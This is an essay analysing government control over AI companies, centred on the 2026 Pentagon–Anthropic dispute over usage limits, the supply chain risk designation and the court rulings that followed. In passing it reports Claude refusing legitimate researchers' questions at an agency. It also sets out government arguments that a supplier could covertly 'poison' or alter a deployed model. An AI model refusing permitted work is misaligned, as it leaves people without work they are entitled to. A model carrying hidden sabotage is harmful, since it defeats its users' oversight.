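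U.S. Steel is nearly the reverse case. When Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company in June 2025, he insisted on a golden share. The Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration’s investments in corporate stocks raise fears of ‘crony capitalism’* (2026) lists what it covers. The company needs the government's consent to:

- move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh;
- close one plant before mid-2027, or any other before mid-2035;
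- cut prices below a certain point.

The government also appoints one independent director, and most of the board must be US citizens. "We have a golden share, which I control," Trump said. The Hindustan Times editorial *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* reported that the administration had already used its veto to keep an Illinois plant open.

These powers fall short of nationalisation, though Lincicome thought them tantamount to it. Nippon owns the company, paid the previous owners, and chooses the managers, products and customers. Still, the golden share gives the government more power over U.S. Steel than its much more valuable holding gives it over Intel. AI companies should therefore consider which vetoes a government would hold before they consider the size of its stake. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want governments to hold golden shares in AI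 companies so that they can step in when public safety is at risk. A veto over a company's usage policy would be more useful to the Pentagon than a 10% stake on Intel's terms.

### One customer, or permission to release

An AI company that stayed private but sold only to the Pentagon would depend on the state without being owned by it. The Pentagon could bankrupt the company by leaving, and would have a lot of influence over what it built next. But the owners could still change the managers, turn down a contract, look for other customers or close the business. Many arms manufacturers are in nearly this position. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that American AI companies will probably end up in a similar one, as private firms with classified projects, security clearances and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

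The Hindustan Times editorial put OpenAI's revenue at about $2 billion a month. At that rate, the $200 million ceiling on its 2025 Pentagon contract equals about three days' revenue, so threatening to withdraw that money gives the government little influence over the company.

The US government has already intervened in model releases. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models, then lifted the restrictions after negotiations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. A June executive order asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government review 30 days before release.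 The review is officially voluntary, but The Cairo Review says that several executives now believe the government expects it.

These companies are not nationalised either. The government could stop Anthropic from selling a model but couldn't make it train one, and Anthropic's owners kept their shares and their choice of managers. But the veto has no published criteria, so a company that needs permission to release its main product has a reason to cooperate on everything else, including military contracts. Of the mild forms of control, this one could most easily turn into command over the company, because without its main product the company has very little to sell.

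### Which form does the warning mean?

The argument from Karp's warning depends heavily on what "takeover" means. Founders have good reason to doubt that the government could or would take permanent ownership of their companies. The government has shown that it can impose release controls or take a small shareholding, but some companies might prefer these to the Pentagon's terms.

Combining the likelihood of mild forms of state control with the severity of extreme ones exaggerates the risk of refusing military work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing raises the chance of release controls from 50% to 60% and the chance of losing the company from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that release controls are twice as bad as accepting the military's terms, and that losing the company is 50 times as bad. If the harm of accepting is 1, the added expected harm of refusing is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from release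 controls plus 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 from losing the company. The total is 0.7, so refusing is still the better choice. Multiplying the ten-point rise in the chance of release controls by the harm of losing the company gives 0.1 × 50 = 5, which wrongly makes the case for signing look overwhelming.

Cost is one reason to expect milder forms of state control. HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* says that requisitioning OpenAI and Anthropic would cost trillions of dollars. The government can order a company to hold back a model at almost no cost and withdraw the order a few weeks later, as it did with Anthropic. A takeover would also raise questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property, which The Cairo Review expects would be hard to settle quickly.

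The officials involved don't seem to want ownership much. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was asked in September 2026 whether the government should own stakes in the big AI companies, he said "I hope not," according to BOL News. Trump was more open to the idea. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he told TIME "I might" when asked, but he had in mind the Intel deal, which left Intel's management in charge.

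At least once, though, the administration has asked for control. In July 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, pressed a small battery company, Pure Lithium, to give the government a 51% stake. He said the Pentagon and other agencies needed this in order to use its batteries. The company offered 9.9% and walked away when the department held out for 51%. Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* asks why a customer would need to own its supplier when it could test the batteries and buy them. Cato opposes government stakes on principle, but the question is fair. A battery startup matters less to the state than Anthropic does. Still, this is one of the few known cases in which the administration demanded a controlling stake and was refused, and there is no report that it then tried to seize the company.

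A model is also easier to separate from its maker than a factory is. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can use it on its own terms, whatever the supplier later decides. Downloadable models already allow this. But the weights give the government only the current model, and Hegseth wants each new one within 30 days. For that he needs the researchers to keep working, and a hostile takeover might drive them out.

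A crisis could change all this, as Akash pointed out. The Cairo Review names four developments that might push Washington towards tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only military dependence has much to do with whether a company accepts the Pentagon's terms, and it grows as companies cooperate, because the armed forces can come to depend only on models that companies sell them.

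## May a supplier decide how the military uses its AI?

For military purposes, a government needs these powers only if a supplier might refuse. The argument's first premise is that states won't accept a refusal over a militarily decisive technology, and many people think states are right not to.

Two opposing essays came out within days of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Ben Thompson, who writes a technology business newsletter, argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that the United States could not tolerate a company with so much independent power. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published *Clawed* on 2 March 2026 and called the government's response an attack on private property. They disagreed less about the contract. Ball conceded that companies probably shouldn't try to set contract terms like Anthropic's and that the military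 shouldn't agree to them, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Thompson did not want the government to destroy Anthropic.

### Who answers for the use of force

Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but not Dario Amodei, who wanted the Pentagon to accept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Thompson asked what should settle such questions if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or "corporate executives" should regulate the military. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) sided with Thompson and called his essay a case against "corporatocracy", but mentioned that the journalist Nilay Patel had read the same passage as a case for fascism.

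In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), the economist Russ Roberts asked Ball to make the Pentagon's case. Ball said a company that writes such limits into a contract is using private power to set public policy, and he thought there was some truth in this argument.

But elected governments had agreed to the limits. According to Ball, the Biden administration accepted both in 2024, and the Trump administration accepted them again in the summer of 2025, when it expanded the work. Either could have refused. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract or invited new bids (University of Oxford expert comment, 2026). Accountability therefore gave the Pentagon a good reason to stop buying from Anthropic, but it is much harder to see how it justified punishing the company for its terms.

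The accountability argument would be stronger if every capable company insisted on the same limits, because the government would have no other supplier and a few executives would be making national policy. Anthropic briefly had some of that power in February 2026, when it had the only frontier model on classified networks. But xAI agreed to put Grok on those networks the same week that Hegseth denounced Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours after he did.

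People who make this argument also tend to use "elected leaders" to mean the defence secretary. Gruber noticed that Congress played no part in the affair. If Congress passed a law on military AI, it would bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers, and nobody could reasonably call it corporate rule.

A writer for Lawfare suggested imagining the dispute with the politics reversed. If xAI refused to let a future administration use Grok for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, that president should surely be able to drop xAI. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set limits has to allow xAI the same right, and has to let governments stop using either company's AI.

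### Whether the law is enough

The Pentagon's second point is that a supplier's limits add nothing because the law already binds the military. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is illegal and that autonomous weapons as they now stand would probably violate international law. An "any lawful use" term therefore arguably excludes both, which makes it puzzling that the two sides fought over it.

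Part of the answer is that much of what most people would call mass surveillance is legal. Ball gave the example of a weather app that needs its user's location. The app's maker can sell that data, and a government agency can buy it without a warrant. The agency can combine it with satellite images and web-browsing records, also for sale, and learn a great deal about one person. In many areas of national security law, Ball said, this doesn't count as surveillance because the data was commercially available.

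Analysts needed a lot of time to study one person's data, so agencies did it only for important targets, and this protected most people. A capable model removes that limit, and an agency could examine everybody without Congress changing the law. Amodei gave this as his reason for an explicit ban. Thompson admitted that many safeguards had been "friction", and he wanted new laws and stronger oversight.

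Emil Michael said publicly that the Department doesn't spy on Americans' domestic communications, even through commercial data, and that doing so would be unlawful. But thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* quotes the journalist Ross Andersen, who reported that the talks failed because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. If Andersen is right, the two sides disagreed about how Claude would be used, not just about wording.

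In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that "all lawful purposes" covers nearly everything, because only a few statutes limit what weapons the military can use. Thompson's own essay also weakens his side's case. He calls international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it, but by that test a ban on domestic surveillance is weak too if the surveillance is secret and a court might not rule on it until years later. He acknowledges that the Snowden leaks showed how creatively the National Security Agency could interpret the law.

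Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* went further and doubted that this Department would obey the law at all. That is a reason to distrust an "any lawful use" term, but hardly a reason to trust Anthropic's version, because a customer that ignores statutes would probably ignore a contract too.

The state's best reply is that Congress should fill the gaps and a company has no authority to do so. Consistent with this, Ball said that if the two limits mattered so much to Anthropic, it should have refused in 2024 to sell anything for classified use until Congress had written them into law. Anthropic would then have been an ordinary seller declining a sale, but it would have had little influence over what happened next, since a rival could have taken the work without asking for any limits.

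### What the maker knows and what a commander needs

Anthropic's second reason for its limit on weapons was that frontier models are, in Amodei's words, "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets without a human. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

A company that has watched its model fail in testing should warn its customers. It is less obvious that the company should also have a veto, because armed forces often use equipment with known faults when the alternative seems worse. The reliability argument also weakens as models improve, and Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The argument doesn't support the limit on surveillance, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more dangerous.

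Luckey objected that such limits are impossible to apply. He asked what counts as autonomous, and whether it is defensive to park a carrier group off the coast of a country that objects. These are fair questions, but "lawful" isn't precise either, and someone has to interpret whichever word the contract uses, a role the Pentagon wanted for itself.

The Department of War argued that commanders can't depend on a supplier's consent in battle. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department told the court people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the judges found this fear reasonable.

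The most alarming version of this argument had little evidence. Officials spread stories that Anthropic might pull its service in the middle of a mission. Ball said he doubted them and wanted to see whether government lawyers would repeat them under oath. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

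A more modest version of this argument is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and the model keeps that training on the classified network. At one agency, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions, though Anthropic later fixed the problem. A refusal at a bad moment affects a soldier the same way whether Anthropic decided on it that morning or trained it into the model a year earlier.

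### Refusing to sell, setting limits and interfering

People in this debate use words like "refusal" and "veto" for three different acts. A company can refuse to sell, sell with limits that the customer agrees to beforehand, or interfere after delivery by switching off or altering something the customer already relies on. The military learns of a refusal or a limit early enough to look for another supplier or plan around the limit. If the supplier interferes during an operation, it may be too late to do either.

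Drug companies have tried all three with American prisons. In 2011 Hospira stopped making sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic used in lethal injections. The same year the Danish company Lundbeck told its distributors not to supply pentobarbital to prisons that carry out executions, and in 2016 Pfizer placed similar limits on seven drugs. The death penalty was lawful in the states concerned and elected legislators had chosen to keep it, but nobody seriously claimed that the companies therefore had to supply the drugs.

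Two drug companies that tried to stop prisons from using their drugs in executions after delivery had to persuade a judge, because they couldn't block the use themselves. In 2017 the wholesaler McKesson sued Arkansas to recover a drug that it said the prison service had bought without revealing the purpose. A judge blocked the use of the drug, but the state's Supreme Court overruled her and the executions went ahead. The next year the manufacturer Alvogen made a similar claim in Nevada, and a judge halted an execution hours before it was due.

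States reacted by buying from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, keeping their suppliers' names secret and changing the method of execution, as Alabama did when it used nitrogen gas in January 2024. No state took over a drug company. The Pentagon could fairly answer that an army can't postpone an enemy attack the way a state can postpone an execution.

The Starlink case is closer to war. In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and lost their connection. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had turned down an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted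 the correction.

Isaacson first wrote that Musk interfered with a service he had already supplied, while Musk says he declined to extend it. In either case the drones failed, and the Ukrainians seem to have learned of the gap too late to plan for it. Musk was entitled not to offer coverage in Crimea, but SpaceX should have made clear where the service stopped. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a cut-off around Kherson in September 2022 while Ukrainian troops were advancing, though SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it happened, it was the worst kind of interference, because soldiers were relying on the connection.

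One reader of Noahpinion complained that Musk had been "basically conducting foreign policy", and thought that if the government needed to nationalise AI, it should nationalise satellites too. The Pentagon instead dealt with its dependence on Musk by becoming his customer. In June 2023 it said it had signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine.

Suppose a company offers to sell the US Air Force a missile on condition that nobody fires it at power stations. The Air Force would probably buy a different missile. If it did accept, the decision would be strange, but accountable officials would have made it. A hidden device that disabled the missile near power stations would be sabotage. A missile openly sold with a maximum range of 300 kilometres also leaves many targets out of reach, but nobody minds, because the Air Force knows the range when it buys.

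An AI model trained to refuse certain requests is somewhere between the short-range missile and the sabotaged one. If the supplier has described the refusals and the military has tested them, the model is more like the short-range missile. But nobody can list in advance every request a model will refuse, whereas a manufacturer can state a missile's range. This seems to me the Pentagon's strongest argument against built-in limits, and better testing would only partly answer it.

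Ball pointed out that real missile contracts don't say "all lawful use" either, and that commercial software often comes with restrictions, even when the government buys it. He also distinguished technical limits from policy limits. A rule against relying on a model to pick targets because it makes mistakes is mostly technical. His example of a policy limit was a company allowing its model to be used only in wars declared by Congress, which would rule out nearly every war the United States has fought since 1945. The Constitution does give Congress the power to declare war, but a software licence is an odd way to enforce that.

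### Why contracts make poor rules

A contract that both sides accept can still be a bad way to govern military AI. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, makes that case in a Lawfare article, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Regulation by contract, as she calls it, binds only the companies that sign. Anthropic's limits would not have applied to xAI, and the public has no vote on either company's terms.

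Suppliers also have weak means of enforcing their terms. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and claim money later. The AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the main federal purchasing rules. Their only dispute procedure is whatever the two sides negotiated. If the model reaches soldiers through an integrator such as Palantir, what the developer can enforce may depend on a separate contract.

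Tillipman used OpenAI's deal to show how much can depend on one word. After a public backlash, Altman announced an amendment under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. If an analyst asked the model to trace a foreign agent's contacts in a large set of phone-location data, and the answer included detailed profiles of 200 Americans, it would be unclear whether that surveillance was intentional. The amendment also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the Pentagon to interpret the limit.

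OpenAI relies mainly on its own filters and cleared staff, a "safety stack" that it says it controls and can update. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because filters can stop a use before it happens. But she asks which takes precedence if the filters block something that the "any lawful use" term allows. OpenAI hasn't published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell.

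If OpenAI has described the deal accurately, OpenAI can interfere more after delivery than Anthropic could with a copy of Claude on a closed network. The Pentagon accepted this while accusing Anthropic of wanting a veto. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's structure leaves the government to interpret the limits. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

A supplier's last resort is to withdraw its AI, but the government may not let it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until there was a replacement.

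The Pentagon's terms have the same weakness, since they can spread without a vote in Congress. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar "any lawful" clause for its own contracts. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observed that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, which would leave both the Pentagon and the companies with less freedom.

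### The nuclear comparison

In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison literally and argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. To the extent that AI is as important as nuclear weapons, he argued, Anthropic could either accept a "subservient position" or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

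Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) noted the irony that Anthropic had helped persuade people that frontier AI needed controls like those on nuclear technology, and the government was now using that argument against it. This makes it awkward for Anthropic to reject the comparison, even if it is inaccurate. Ball called it "quite poor". A warhead has one use, whereas he expects AI to become part of how people learn and express themselves. Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, noted that people are allowed to own cars, even though a driver can kill a crowd, because banning cars would devastate the economy.

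Smith still sided with Thompson and advised the companies to submit. He wrote that an American can own a gun but not a nuclear bomb, because a state has to keep its monopoly on force. AI developers expect their technology to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so asking to keep full control of it is like asking to keep a private nuclear bomb.

But this reasoning supports more than cooperation. Nobody would let a company keep its own nuclear arsenal just because it also sold warheads to the Air Force on generous terms. The US government owns its warheads, even though private contractors run the plant that assembles them. If frontier AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, no private firm should own it, however cooperative it is.

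An "any lawful use" term covers only the government's use of the model. The company still holds the weights, trains the next version and sells to other customers. Smith worried that whoever commanded the company with the first superintelligence would be "Emperor of Earth", and signing a Pentagon contract wouldn't reduce that person's power.

So the nuclear comparison gives Anthropic no reason to sign, whether or not it is sound. If it is sound, OpenAI, Google and xAI are as exposed as Anthropic despite having signed. Thompson could reply that by subservience he meant much more than accepting a contract term, and that a company should leave every important decision about its models to the government. That would be consistent, but the state would then effectively be running the company, which is what cooperation was supposed to prevent.

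### What states have put up with

The premise has a mixed record as a forecast. The Pentagon tolerated Google's withdrawal in 2018, Anthropic's limits in 2024 and 2025, and Musk's decision about Crimea, but it became much less tolerant in 2026. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, the ruling that upheld one of Anthropic's two designations could also expose other American suppliers to designation if their restrictions get in the military's way. A company that insists on limits now risks being officially blacklisted as well as losing a contract.

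Even in 2026, the government tolerated some control by a supplier it found useful. Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

Thompson could fairly say that the premise hasn't really been tested, because it is about militarily decisive technology and he accepted in March that current models didn't rival the US military. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, published after the government had acted against Anthropic's Mythos model, he wrote that if Mythos wasn't powerful enough to justify drastic action, the next model would be, "or the one after that". He may be right, but this forecast is very hard to disprove, since whenever a government tolerates a supplier's limits he can say that the model wasn't yet powerful enough.

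His two options for Anthropic also left out what happened. The company refused to give way and stayed independent, and the Pentagon found other suppliers and barred Anthropic from its contracts. In November 2026 Anthropic was still fighting the ban in court.

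## Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

Until the last week of February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon conducted their dispute mostly through polite emails, which came out in the lawsuits that followed. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial, so she had to rely on facts that neither side seriously disputed.

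### The talks over two prohibited uses

The Pentagon had no complaint about Anthropic's security when the talks began. It had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 it had signed the agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They were otherwise permissive, and by January 2026 military users could have Claude analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations.

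In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft clauses by email.

Amodei gave Michael the same reasons he gave in public, and added that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Michael asked him to trust the Department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

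Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, denied, like Michael, that it wanted to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. He said in February that it didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement either, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Details of the talks leaked to the press, and Hegseth said the Department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both worried about the "noise".

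### The ultimatum of 24 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to the account Heck later gave the court, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He didn't say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or insecure.

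He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic hadn't accepted "all lawful uses" by then, the Department would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its affiliates or any other federal agency. He warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on defence supplies, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

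Only the warning about the Defense Production Act resembled a step towards takeover, and even that would have left the company with its owners.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

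### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. If Anthropic wasn't helpful during that time, he said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply".

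A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Anthropic would still have to supply the Department for up to six months.

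Agencies began to comply the same day. State Department officials passed on instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and on Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until Tuesday 3 March. He signed it under two laws, Section 3252 and FASCSA, and Anthropic received the notice the next day. Michael was still working on a contract on the morning of 4 March. After reading Anthropic's latest draft, he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

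### Michael's reasons for the designation

Michael had set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the result. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said it rose further when the company used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally when its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during fighting, and that the Department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

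He later explained the "approval role" to the court. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. The complaint has some substance, because an officer in combat could hardly make such a call. But without that option, the officer would have had no way to get an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

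The complaint that Anthropic had questioned a military operation was based on one remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. The government's documents don't make clear whether the executive doubted the operation's legality or just Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Department before the ban that Anthropic didn't object to it.

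Evidence in the lawsuit undermined the fear that Anthropic could shut Claude down on the battlefield. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company hands over a finished model, which doesn't change by itself. Once the Department has installed it, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account. On 17 March Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he wrote only about the risk in model updates.

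The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said Anthropic was different because the Department no longer trusted the company.

They also argued that this risk existed whatever the contract said. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic therefore couldn't have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, even though Hegseth had offered it that option three days earlier. The government could reply that signing would have restored some trust, but a supplier willing to poison its own model would presumably also sign a contract it meant to break.

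### Essential and dangerous at once

Judge Lin thought that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while designating the company meant treating it as a danger to national security.

The government's later behaviour was also puzzling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out to the appeals court that it had to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the Department forbade other contractors to use it. In April, a few weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

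A government can both need something and fear it. Germany relied on Russian gas for years, and that reliance made Russia's control of the supply dangerous. The Pentagon could make the same argument about Claude, because the more it depended on the model, the more a refusal would hurt. That would also explain the six months, since replacing an important military system takes time.

But this defence only covers the danger that Anthropic would refuse. If the danger was that Anthropic would secretly corrupt the model, it made little sense to keep using it during a war or to threaten to force the company to supply more of it.

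In California, the government answered that it would have stopped negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued talks. She reasoned that if officials were content to make a deal with Anthropic privately while denouncing it in public, they were punishing it for the publicity, not over the contract terms. The appeals court in Washington took the government's side on this point. It found that the Department's work with Anthropic after the designation had been limited, a finding that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought was hard to reconcile with the facts.

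### What the two laws require

Section 3252 and FASCSA both let the defence secretary exclude a "supply chain risk", but FASCSA, passed in 2018, defines the term more broadly. Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that enemies would attack military networks through a globalised computer industry. The Department's 2012 instructions referred to sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

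A supplier's challenge to an exclusion under FASCSA goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, while a challenge under Section 3252 starts in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and the other in California.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" it | A person may sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
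| What the exclusion covers | Technology for the Department's national security systems | The Department's purchases of information technology more broadly |
| What the secretary must do | Consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure will do, and explain this to Congress | Much the same, and also give the supplier notice and a chance to reply, which he may postpone in an emergency |
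| Who ruled on Anthropic's case | Judge Lin, in California | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Neither law let Hegseth bar every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that this order had no basis in statute and asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth hadn't meant it. At an earlier hearing, they had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

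### The ruling in California

On 26 March, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. It did not cover the FASCSA designation, which was not before her. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency halt to the injunction, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

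Her final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every claim. She read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as sabotage and hacking. She wrote that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, however stubbornly, is not committing such acts. Many companies that sell software to the Pentagon could insert something harmful into an update, so that possibility couldn't set Anthropic apart.

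She also found that the Department had skipped its own safeguards. Its rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was also the Department's negotiator, wrote it instead. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would do, but he gave no sign of having considered one. The obvious alternative was to drop Claude through ordinary procurement, with the help Amodei had offered. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, also remarked that the Department hadn't simply wound down the relationship in the usual way.

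Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the ban, and Judge Lin held that this breached its right to due process. She thought this mattered in practice because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about shutting down a deployed model.

Her finding on free speech was the most serious for the government. To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government could still win by showing it would have responded the same way without the speech.

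She found the motive in the officials' statements. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael had cited its behaviour in the press as a source of risk. The two limits had also been in force for two years, but no one at the Pentagon recorded a supply chain concern until after the dispute became public. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract term.

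That reply has some force, because the Pentagon's demand and the publicity came within a few months of each other, so the timing fits both explanations. But Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains only why the Department would change supplier, not why a housing regulator and the Treasury also had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to stop buying it for purposes unrelated to defence. At the hearing, the government's lawyer didn't help his side when he wouldn't give a yes or no to the judge's question about whether officials could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

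Anthropic lost one major claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against the rest of the ruling.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, gave the best short case against the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that officials can't end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to want a different supplier, but a weaker reason to call the present one a potential saboteur, as Section 3252 requires.

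### The ruling in Washington

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on, but agreed to hear it quickly. The three judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during a war.

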